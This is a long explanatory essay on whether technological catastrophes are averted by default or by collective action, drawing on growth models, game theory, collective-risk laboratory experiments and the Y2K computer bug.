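# Is technological catastrophe averted by collective action or by default?

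## What "by default" means and why joint action may be needed

A technological catastrophe is continent-wide or worldwide harm caused by an invention. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have raised fears of one. The worst of these fears have not come true so far, and writers disagree about why. Some hold that ordinary behavior is enough to contain such dangers, because firms lose customers when their products kill, governments protect their own territory, and engineers repair what breaks. Others credit collective action, a joint effort by many people, firms or states to achieve something none of them could have achieved alone, whether through protest, law, treaty or shared restraint.

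Both camps appeal to much the same history, and survival so far is consistent with either view. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes "an ever-changing series of popular predictions" that industry would destroy civilization, and lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls teachers telling him that he would probably die of nuclear war, climate change, acid rain or the ozone hole. He draws the opposite lesson, writing that none of these dangers had an obvious market solution and that the progress on each came from institutions people built for the purpose.

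### Three meanings of "default"

Part of the dispute is about what "by default" means. If ten towns on one river all dump the same solvent into it and continue at today's rate, the fish will almost certainly die. This is a no-change projection, which extends the present trend and assumes nobody reacts.

Some towns and factories will react for their own reasons. A town that drinks from the river will buy a filter, and a factory will change solvents if the new one is cheaper. The default outcome is what happens when each person, firm and state follows its existing incentives and no new joint effort begins. Suppose there is then a 70 percent chance that the fish die.

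A forecaster who knows the towns may expect more than that. Newspapers will report dead fish, voters will complain, and the councils may sign an agreement. If an agreement has an 80 percent chance and would cut the risk from 70 percent to 5 percent, the all-things-considered forecast is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 70, or 18 percent.

Suppose one resident says that the fish will be fine by default, and a neighbor says that they will die by default. Both may accept every number above, because the first is giving the forecast and the second is giving the default outcome. Confusing the two can do damage, because residents who hear "18 percent" and decide that the agreement is not worth the trouble raise the risk back to 70 percent.

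Forecasts about AI contain the same ambiguity. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) says that "substantial AI regulation will likely occur by default", which counts a large joint effort as part of the default. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes some of the wide gap between estimates of AI risk to unstated assumptions, since some forecasters assume that firms will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others do not. It proposes that each prediction give one estimate if the world responds and another if it does not.

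The effect of collective action is the difference between the outcome under a joint effort and the default outcome, which in the river example are 5 percent and 70 percent. A no-change projection exaggerates this effect, and an all-things-considered forecast hides it. However, existing incentives include the laws, courts and treaties that earlier joint efforts left behind. A chemical firm that cleans up because it fears a lawsuit is following its incentives, but those incentives exist because a legislature once acted. The default outcome therefore depends on the starting date one chooses.

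### Safety that customers pay for

Firms supply a good deal of safety without any new campaign. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls this market-supplied safety, and commercial aviation is his main example. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, entered service in 1952, and three of the aircraft soon broke up in mid-air. Sales never recovered. De Havilland strengthened the pressurized cabin against metal fatigue, and rival manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer jets. Over the past fifty years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly fifty. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He chose backward-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but which airlines don't install because passengers hate them. In software, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racial slurs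 from Twitter users in 2016, which gave other developers a commercial reason to find training methods that suppress such output.

According to Nielsen, the mechanism works when the customer is harmed immediately and can see the source of the harm. It works badly when the harm is slow, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties or everyone together, as with air pollution. Non-market safety is safety that benefits everyone but that no firm profits enough from providing. Fire protection is largely of this kind. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it as of 2014, much of it under building codes that many people dislike.

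Even in the good cases, two facts weaken the argument that the market produced the safety. Nielsen grants that the market often had "a regulatory assist", so the record of aviation cannot show what airlines would have done without inspectors or accident investigators. And many car makers long opposed seat-belt laws, even though seat belts protect the buyer. Visible, immediate harm to customers makes the market more likely to supply safety but does not guarantee it.

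### Sleepwalk bias

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) offers another reason to expect good outcomes. Schubert argues that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of resource exhaustion, and the year 2000 computer bug. He attributes this bias to two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and speakers blur the difference between a prediction (what they would bet on) and a warning (what they expect if nobody acts).

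A warning can also change the risk it describes. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 60 percent if forecasters announce no danger, and every ten points of announced risk scare people into precautions that cut the true risk by five points. If forecasters announce 60 percent, the true risk falls to 30 percent, and they later seem to have exaggerated. An announcement of 40 percent would be accurate, because the precautions it prompts would bring the true risk down to 40. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that such a stable answer exists whenever the true risk responds smoothly to the announced one. An accurate forecast is therefore usually possible, but it has to account for how people will respond to it. A list of failed dire predictions will include some that failed because people believed them.

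Schubert does not hold that people always wake up. He lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will occur, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
- People can see the danger, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to outweigh nearer concerns.
- Conflict or free riding stands in the way and is hard to overcome.
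- The problem proves technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a danger that was hard to observe, the First World War as a case of conflict, and climate change as a case of both weak salience and free riding. Readers of the essay added the *Titanic*, whose officers had more than two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but did not. Schubert replied that his claim is about the average: people predict sleepwalking more often than it happens. One reader objected that nobody can check this without a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to gather. The objection stands, because averted disasters and ignored warnings are both easy to find, and Schubert counts neither.

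Even if Schubert is right about the average, his argument affects the forecast but not the default outcome. He writes that in most or all of his examples, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not acted "with determination and ingenuity". His argument gives us reason to expect such effort, some of it collective. He warns against relaxing because of it, since an optimistic prediction can defeat itself as easily as a pessimistic one.

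### Do richer societies buy their way to safety?

Economists have a more formal case for optimism: as people grow richer, they give up more consumption for safety. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models an economy that produces consumption goods and safety goods. The hazard rate δ, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe ends civilization, follows the equation

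δ = k · C^ε · H^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total safety spending and k is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β how strongly safety spending lowers it. If a society always gives the same share of its resources to safety, and ε is larger than β, the hazard grows without limit and civilization does not survive. Growth alone is thus no protection in this model. What can rescue the society is a change in how it spends. One more car means less to a rich person than to a poor one, while staying alive means more, so workers and scientists move into safety as incomes rise. For moderate gaps between ε and β the hazard can then climb, peak and fall, an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. If ε exceeds β by too much and research yields diminish too fast, nothing helps.

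The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, that technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, whereas the model ties them to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a different equation:

δ = k · A^α · x^β

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that society consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, through research, monitoring or bans. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Long-run survival then has a positive probability only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. They set γ at 1.5, in line with standard estimates, so doubling consumption cuts the value of one more unit to about 35 percent of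 what it was.

In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, rises for roughly another 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance, because society spends less time in the dangerous middle period. The authors chose several of these numbers for illustration, so the shape of the curve matters more than its height. Other papers make different assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a gentler formula, in which the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and still reaches sharp warnings. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that the direction of its result depends on modeling choices, including how a richer society values consumption.

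The more serious question is who chooses x. In the 2019 version a single "representative agent" divides the resources, and in the 2024 version a planner does so for the whole of civilization. Neither model includes separate countries or firms that could leave safety spending to one another. Carl Shulman, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, criticized the first draft for this, and a reader quoted him beneath *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that announced the paper. Shulman wrote that the model is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". By the same reasoning, he pointed out, the world would have no nuclear arsenals and spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war. Even the largest state is a small fraction of the world, and politicians care more about their term of office than about national results, let alone global ones.

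Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they "have assumed that policy is optimal" and concede in general terms that bad policy could shrink or even reverse the benefit of growth. The abstract of the newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), still refers to "a planner's willingness to pay for safety".

Their 2024 equation allows a rough estimate of how much the planner matters. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own x, and the world's hazard depends on the average. Each country would suffer the whole catastrophe, but its own restraint moves the average only a tenth as much as restraint by all ten. With the simulation's parameters, and if the value each country places on its future stays the same, the countries begin to make sacrifices about 75 years later than the planner would. Once they do, the hazard is about six times as high as under the planner (10 to the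 power β/(β + γ − 1), which is 10^0.8). It still falls in the long run, so the wealth effect does not disappear. But this estimate leaves out rivalry. Shulman also complained that fear of conquest can drive states to spend on dangerous weapons at any level of income, and no version of the hazard equation has a term for that. The growth model describes how a world that already acts as one would behave as it became richer, so it gives little support to the view that such a world arrives by default.

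### Free riding and two payoff tables

The case for joint action starts with the fact that some kinds of safety are public goods, because nobody can keep others from enjoying them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) writes that markets undersupply such goods. Each party hopes to free ride, enjoying the benefit while others provide it.

An example shows how this can happen among parties who all want to be safe. Two states, A and B, can each pay for a safety measure that costs 6. Each measure gives both states a benefit of 4, whoever pays for it. If both pay, each receives 8 and spends 6, so each gains 2. If only A pays, A ends with 4 − 6 = −2 and B with 4. In the table, A's result comes first.

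| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A does not pay | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by not paying, whether B pays (4 against 2) or not (0 against −2). B faces the same choice, so neither pays and both get 0, though each would get 2 if both paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the waste grows with the number of parties. With a hundred states, one measure costing 6 would yield benefits of 400, but each state would still decline to pay for it.

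Now suppose states that pay also restrict trade with those that don't, which lowers the payoff to free riding from 4 to 1. Everything else stays the same.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| A does not pay | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A now prefers to pay as well (2 against 1). If B does not, A still prefers not to. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if enough others do. Both paying and neither paying are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should pay only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to pay. An agreement between the two is self-enforcing, since a state that expects the other to keep it has no reason to break it. But somebody has to create that expectation, for example through a public promise, a treaty or a visible first move.

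Repetition can have the same effect on the original game. Suppose that A and B play the first table repeatedly, and that each stops paying forever once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 4 once and nothing afterward, while a party that keeps paying gains 2 every round. Cheating is therefore no better than continuing to pay if the chance of another round is at least one half. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the required chance rises to about 71 percent. Agreements among rivals therefore depend on verification, the ability of each party to check on the others, and on how quickly it works.

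Both tables assume that every party would like to avoid the disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped that assumption in a 2019 paper that Nielsen discusses at length. Bostrom describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features: states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. His Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves this condition. Nielsen contrasts this with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to reach such a point even if the condition persists. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at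 all confident that it is false. Game theory cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on which inventions are possible and how cheap they turn out to be.

### How to judge what would have happened

Whether joint effort averted a disaster depends on what would have happened without that effort. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but investigators have three main ways to estimate it.

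Researchers can compare places that acted with places that did not. If countries that spent little on the year 2000 bug fared as well as countries that spent a lot, the spending looks less necessary. The comparison misleads if the countries that spent little had less to lose, or if they benefited from repairs that others had paid for. It is weakest for the dangers that most require joint action. The whole world shares one ozone layer, so efforts to protect it left no unaffected country for comparison.

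Where no comparison exists, scientists can model the world without the action. The result depends heavily on the baseline they choose. If they assume pollution would have kept growing at its old rate, they credit a treaty with improvements that firms would have made anyway to save money or avoid lawsuits. A fairer model removes only the treaty and lets firms and states respond to their own incentives. Since nobody knows exactly how they would have responded, a range of baselines is more informative than one.

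Historians can also use minutes, diaries and recordings, which sometimes show a leader privately rejecting an option because of what voters or allies would say. These records are better evidence of influence than speeches, in which a leader may have reason to deny giving way to protest. But officials write with later readers in mind, governments release files selectively, and an option that everyone knew to be unpopular may never have reached a meeting. A lack of evidence in the archive therefore does not prove that the public had no influence. Even when minutes show why a government canceled a weapon, they do not show that the weapon would have led to a war.

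## Laboratory games in which a group must reach a target or lose its money

Historical events can't be rerun, but an experimenter can expose many groups to the same danger and change one rule at a time. Economists and psychologists have done this with small games in which a group loses its money unless its members jointly pay to prevent the loss. Most of them had climate change in mind, but the payoffs fit any disaster that many parties can prevent only by acting together.

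### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put 180 students into thirty groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. The players could not talk. If the account held at least €120 at the end, each player kept the money they had not paid in. If it held less, all six risked losing that money, with a 90 percent chance of loss in ten groups, 50 percent in another ten and 10 percent in the rest.

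A player who pays €2 every round gives €20 in total, and six such players reach the target exactly. The table gives the average earnings of this fair sharer and of a free rider who pays nothing.

| Chance of loss | Fair sharer, target reached | Fair sharer, target missed | Free rider, target reached | Free rider, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €2 | €40 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €10 | €40 | €20 |
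| 10% | €20 | €18 | €40 | €36 |

Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent risk, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. At 10 percent risk, six players who all pay nothing can expect to keep €36 each, while reaching the target would leave them with €20, so missing it is not a failure of cooperation. At 50 percent, players can expect €20 either way, but those who pay their fair share also run the risk that the others will not. The whole group clearly gains by cooperating only at 90 percent, where each player keeps €20 instead of an expected €4. Half of the groups still failed at that risk, even though each player gains by paying if the other five pay their share.

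The groups that failed at 90 percent risk had collected about €113 on average, which was €7 short of the target, or little more than €1 a player. The average member had paid in nearly €19 and had a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining €21, an expected payoff of about €2.10. If nobody had paid anything, each member's expected payoff would have been €4. Every euro paid in is wasted if the group misses the target, so a group does worst when it stops just short. With many real dangers, falling short does less harm, since half a cleanup usually prevents some of the damage.

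Free riding can pay even when everyone sees it. If one player gives nothing, the other five can still reach €120 by paying €24 each. They keep €16, which beats the €4 they could expect by giving up, while the free rider keeps €40. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Stefania Innocenti looked for this pattern among 540 students at the University of Nottingham, who played for pounds at 90 percent risk. About 35 percent of them gave less than the fair share of £20. The paper calls all of these players "extortioners", which is too strong a word for someone who gave £18. First-round choices predicted players' totals well, so low contributors mostly stayed low. More than half of the other players gave extra to cover the gap, and most groups reached the target. When four or five of the six gave too little, the rest could rarely make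 up the difference.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Milinski's students knew that their target was €120. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett concludes that if states also know where the threshold is, and crossing it would harm each of them enough, then "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". No state wants to cause the disaster by failing to do its part.

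Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of students. When the groups knew the threshold for disaster, the problem became a coordination game, and most groups cooperated. Uncertainty about how damaging the disaster would be made little difference, because one missing contribution could still cause it. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed.

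Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about a threshold is too much for collective action, then tested the answer on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought by anyone in the group paid each of the ten players €0.05. Each player also held €20 in a separate fund and lost €15 of it if the group bought too few chips. The threshold was 150 chips for some groups, while for others a computerized wheel picked it after the game from a range centered on 150. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made individual pledges, both non-binding.

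Suppose the range runs from 145 to 155, and the other nine players are doing their part to bring the group to 155. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price less the five cents it would have returned. The chance of disaster rises by one in ten, which costs the same player a tenth of €15, or €1.50. Buying the chip is better. If the range runs from 140 to 160, the missing chip raises the chance by only one in twenty, at a cost of €0.75, and holding back is better. All ten players can reason in this way, so the agreement unravels. Gain and loss are equal when the width of the range is

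15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

The group as a whole would gain from full protection under every range in the experiment. Even with the range of 100 to 200, one more €1 chip brings the ten players €0.50 in direct benefits and reduces their expected losses by €1.50, but the buyer receives only €0.20 of that €2.00.

The ranges of 0 and 10 chips are below the dividing line of 15.8, and the others are above it. Barrett and Dannenberg had ten groups play each version.

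| Threshold | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three wider versions, only one group had any chance, and it had cut the risk by just 7 percent. Behavior changed sharply where the theory predicted, which is better evidence for the theory than a steady decline would have been. Players mostly used pledges to announce what they meant to give when the theory predicted cooperation, and to get others to give more when it did not.

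In some games, players know neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Dannenberg and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that groups did especially badly under these conditions, while every group succeeded when the threshold was known. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a study of a related game, cites other experiments in which unknown probabilities did not lead to significantly worse results than known ones.

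### Does an early warning help?

If uncertainty about the threshold is the obstacle, better science might remove it, and climate researchers are looking for signs that a system is close to tipping. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether such a signal can help a group that started playing without knowing the threshold. They recruited 240 people on an Australian campus for a ten-round game like Milinski's and gave each person $40. Groups that fell short were certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions.

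Some groups knew throughout that they needed $120. The rest initially knew only that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before round 6, a third of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another third that it was between $108 and $132.

| What the players knew | Average group total | Average chance of safety | Groups that gave $120 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
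| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% | 3 of 10 |
| Wide warning ($84 to $156) | $109 | 38% | 4 of 10 |
| Narrow warning ($108 to $132) | $124 | 61% | 7 of 10 |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise in safety from 42 to 61 percent is less certain, because with only ten groups in each condition a difference of that size could be chance. The wide warning did not measurably help. The apparent fall in safety, from 42 to 38 percent, is partly due to arithmetic. A group that gives $101 has a 42 percent chance of reaching the threshold if it may lie anywhere up to $240, but only a 24 percent chance once the group knows that the range starts at $84.

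Even with the narrow warning, most groups aimed for about $120, which left an even chance of disaster. A total of $132, or $22 a player, would have removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups reached it.

The same experiment also suggests that uncertainty does not destroy cooperation altogether. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players facing the $0-to-$240 range would have given about $11 as a group, but the actual players gave $101. People who play repeatedly and can watch one another contribute far more than narrow self-interest predicts, though in this game they were still more likely than not to lose.

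Real warnings may be less useful than the experimental ones. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that signals of a tipping point can be false alarms or fail to appear, and tend to arrive when little time is left to act. The surest way to locate a threshold is to come close to it. Hurlstone's warnings also left the expected threshold at $120, so nobody knows how the players would have reacted if told it was nearer than they had thought.

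Milinski and Innocenti tested whether people need to be hurt before they act by adding smaller disasters on the way to the large one in their Nottingham game. In thirty groups, every player lost £1 whenever the group was behind schedule at the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In another thirty, the penalties rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Contributions rose before the checkpoints and fell again afterward, and both sets of groups reached the final target about as often as thirty groups that faced no such losses. Low contributors did not change their behaviour, and the heavier penalties used up money that some groups needed for the final target. However, the players learned nothing new from these losses, since they had known the target and the risk from the start. A real warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe, may persuade people that a danger exists, which this experiment could not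 test.

### Inequality and promises

States differ greatly in wealth and in how much they have done to cause a problem. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, built such differences into the game with a 50 percent risk of loss. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds, taking €2 a round from every player in the equal groups. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so half the group entered round 4 with €28 and the other half with €40. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups.

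Other groups could announce twice during the game what they planned to give. These announcements were not binding, but success rose to seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones. With so few groups, the increase from two to six among unequal groups is suggestive but not firm. Early giving by the rich distinguished the unequal groups that succeeded. Rich players in those groups gave €3.17 on average in round 4, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players gave less. After the game, 90 percent of the poor players and 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more.

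Talk seems to work by keeping willing people from giving up. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages helped cooperative players keep paying when their group was behind, while committed free riders ignored them. Promises help in a coordination game, such as Tavoni's with its known target, but do little in a prisoner's dilemma. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could also make pledges, but fewer than one in five kept them when the range of possible targets was widest.

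### Can students stand in for states?

Success rates in one population do not reliably predict those in another. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the 90 percent version with visitors aged 11 to 73 at a public fair in Barcelona. Every group reached the target, whether its members started with equal or unequal sums, compared with only half of Milinski's groups. The visitors contributed heavily in the early rounds and stopped once they had reached the target. Players who started with €20 gave 71 percent of their money, while those who started with €60 gave 47 percent.

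People whose living depends on a shared resource may also behave differently from students. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, had 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast play a game in groups of four, in which they could talk. They took fish from a stock of 50, and a climate event could make the stock recover much more slowly once it fell below 28. Fishers who faced this danger took less, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know how likely the event was. The paper presents this as contradicting the earlier work on uncertain thresholds, but the conflict is smaller than that because the fishers' threshold was fixed at 28 and only the event was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were sure that a threshold existed but did not know where. The fishers' game does show that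 people who can talk and make agreements will often limit what they take when they face a danger that may never arrive.

Government negotiators act for other people, which adds another complication. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, split groups of twelve into four teams of three, and each team elected a delegate to decide its contribution. In one version, the delegate's two teammates sent messages suggesting an amount. Delegates could ignore them, but contributions fell significantly because delegates gave more weight to the lower suggestion. Public pressure can therefore reduce contributions to a joint effort when some of the public would rather not pay. However, the teammates were thinking of their own earnings in a short game, and had no campaign, press or election to change their minds.

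The experimenters make only modest claims about how well their games predict real events. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution in extrapolating from their game, noting that climate change brings gradual as well as sudden harm and that its losses will fall unequally. Milinski and Innocenti say such experiments can isolate a mechanism but cannot rank the causes of inaction by importance.

The games also differ from the situation of states and companies in two ways. No player profits from the disaster or gains by getting ahead of the others, whereas a company that holds back alone may lose its market, and a state its security, so in this respect the games overstate the chance of success. They understate it in another respect, because the players cannot sue, tax, fine or refuse to trade with one another, as real governments can. The games are therefore better evidence about which rules help than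 about how often the world will succeed.

### A danger that nobody can locate

For some technologies, nobody knows how far development can go before it becomes catastrophic, or whether such a point exists. The games suggest that fear of reaching one will produce some restraint by default, but probably too little. An uncertain threshold still appears to be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which players gave more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual harm. Research that narrows the uncertainty may have no visible effect on behavior for a long time. In the chip game, narrowing the threshold's possible range from 100 chips to 20 saved no group, while narrowing it further to 10 made four groups certain to be safe.

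The dividing line equals the loss to each player divided by the net cost of one more unit of prevention, which gives some hope for the gravest dangers. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would rise from about 16 chips to about 158, and even with a range of 100 to 200, each player would want to contribute as long as the others did. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss of that size. More expensive prevention would lower the line. If an expensive chip cost €5, as it might when prevention means giving up a profitable technology, the line would fall to about three chips. Having more players also makes cooperation harder. Twenty players who needed about 300 chips, with the same relative uncertainty as in the 145-to-155 version, would face a range 20 chips wide, which exceeds the line of about 16.

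When the threshold for disaster is too uncertain to hold an agreement together, the parties have to create a penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg, and Hurlstone and colleagues, both point to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties can impose such a penalty without knowing where the threshold is, but they must first agree on what counts as breaking the rules, and they must be able to verify compliance.

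## The year 2000 computer bug

Players in the laboratory games often did not know where disaster began, but everyone knew years in advance when the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, could cause failures. Nobody knew how much damage it would do. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Most of the people who ran the repairs think they prevented serious harm. Skeptics point to countries, schools and small firms that did far less and had almost as few problems.

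### The fault and the repairs

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, and many kept the habit after storage became cheap. Such a program reads 00 as 1900. To find the age of a child born in 1995, it subtracts 95 from 00 and gets −95 instead of 5. Martyn Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin took such a child to be 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, also found personal computers whose clocks jumped back to 1980.

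Wrong dates could pass from one system to the next. The programmer Peter de Jager told Columbia Engineering that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one serving as the input of another. A programmer who widened the year to four digits in one program had to change every program that exchanged dates with it. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two-digit years but read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Connected systems then had to agree on the cut-off year. Engineers also worried about embedded systems, the small processors inside elevators, power stations and medical equipment.

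Some large organizations started early. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by the end of 1996, after spending seven years and $30 million on them. In 1997 most audit firms told their clients to have critical systems certified, since auditors could not otherwise approve the accounts of a company that might collapse. Visa prepared to fine member banks whose card terminals rejected cards expiring in 2000.

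Governments mostly got involved later. In February 1998, President Clinton created a council, led by John Koskinen, to coordinate the American effort. Many companies were keeping their test results secret for fear of lawsuits, so Congress passed a law that October limiting the liability of firms that disclosed their findings in good faith. According to Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), organizers also used embarrassment, inviting every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting and expecting governors who had none to appoint one quickly.

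About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half of them probably did not know why they were there. More than 170 came to the next meeting six months later, and nearly all had begun a serious national program. The World Bank funded the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which passed test results and repair methods between countries.

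### What it cost

Nobody kept a common set of accounts. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists several estimates, and Koskinen explained others in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview from the Office of International Information Programs.

| Who spent it | Estimate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.3 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
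| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department, from reports of actual spending |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy that also sold Y2K advice |
| World | $200 billion | Koskinen, assuming the US share was nearly half |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
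| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| World | $300–600 billion | Early forecasts, which Koskinen called "pretty much guesses" |

The Commerce Department's figure has the clearest basis, so $200 billion is more credible than the larger totals. Even that sum overstates the cost of the bug, because many organizations used the occasion to replace old computers they would have replaced within a few years anyway.

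### Evidence that the repairs mattered

Owners could find some failures in advance by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked and let nobody in or out. The computers at a Swedish nuclear reactor could not read the new date and shut the reactor down. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its computerized systems would have stopped, including those that paid benefits and wages. Other tests were less alarming. Of 832 industrial controllers at the food company Kraft, only 83 used dates, and about three of those went wrong.

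Repairs did not prevent every failure. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. A faulty repair cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. But at a conference of Y2K managers, Stuart Umpleby heard that 80 percent of failures were insignificant and 4 percent caused significant interruptions (*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, 2001). Lists of the failures need to be read with some care, because Thomas includes Spain among the countries where reactors shut down, while the Senate committee records only faults in non-critical computers at Spanish plants.

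Koskinen said that if nobody had done any more after early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened in January 2000 and banks could not have worked out what they were owed. The exchange had already repaired its own systems by then, though it also depended on brokers and banks that had not. More importantly, Koskinen's projection assumed that all further work stopped, so it shows that the repairs were necessary, but not that firms would have stopped making them without a presidential council.

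### The argument from unprepared countries

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. He thinks owners of all but a few critical systems should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, as they do with other software bugs. His main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare and suffered no serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travelers to stay away from the country around New Year. Much of Eastern Europe had more urgent problems and almost ignored the bug.

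Much the same happened within the United States. In early 1999, the Senate committee reported that half of small and medium-sized businesses and more than 90 percent of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem. That October, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen*, the government said that over a third of public school districts were not ready. Few small firms or schools reported trouble in January.

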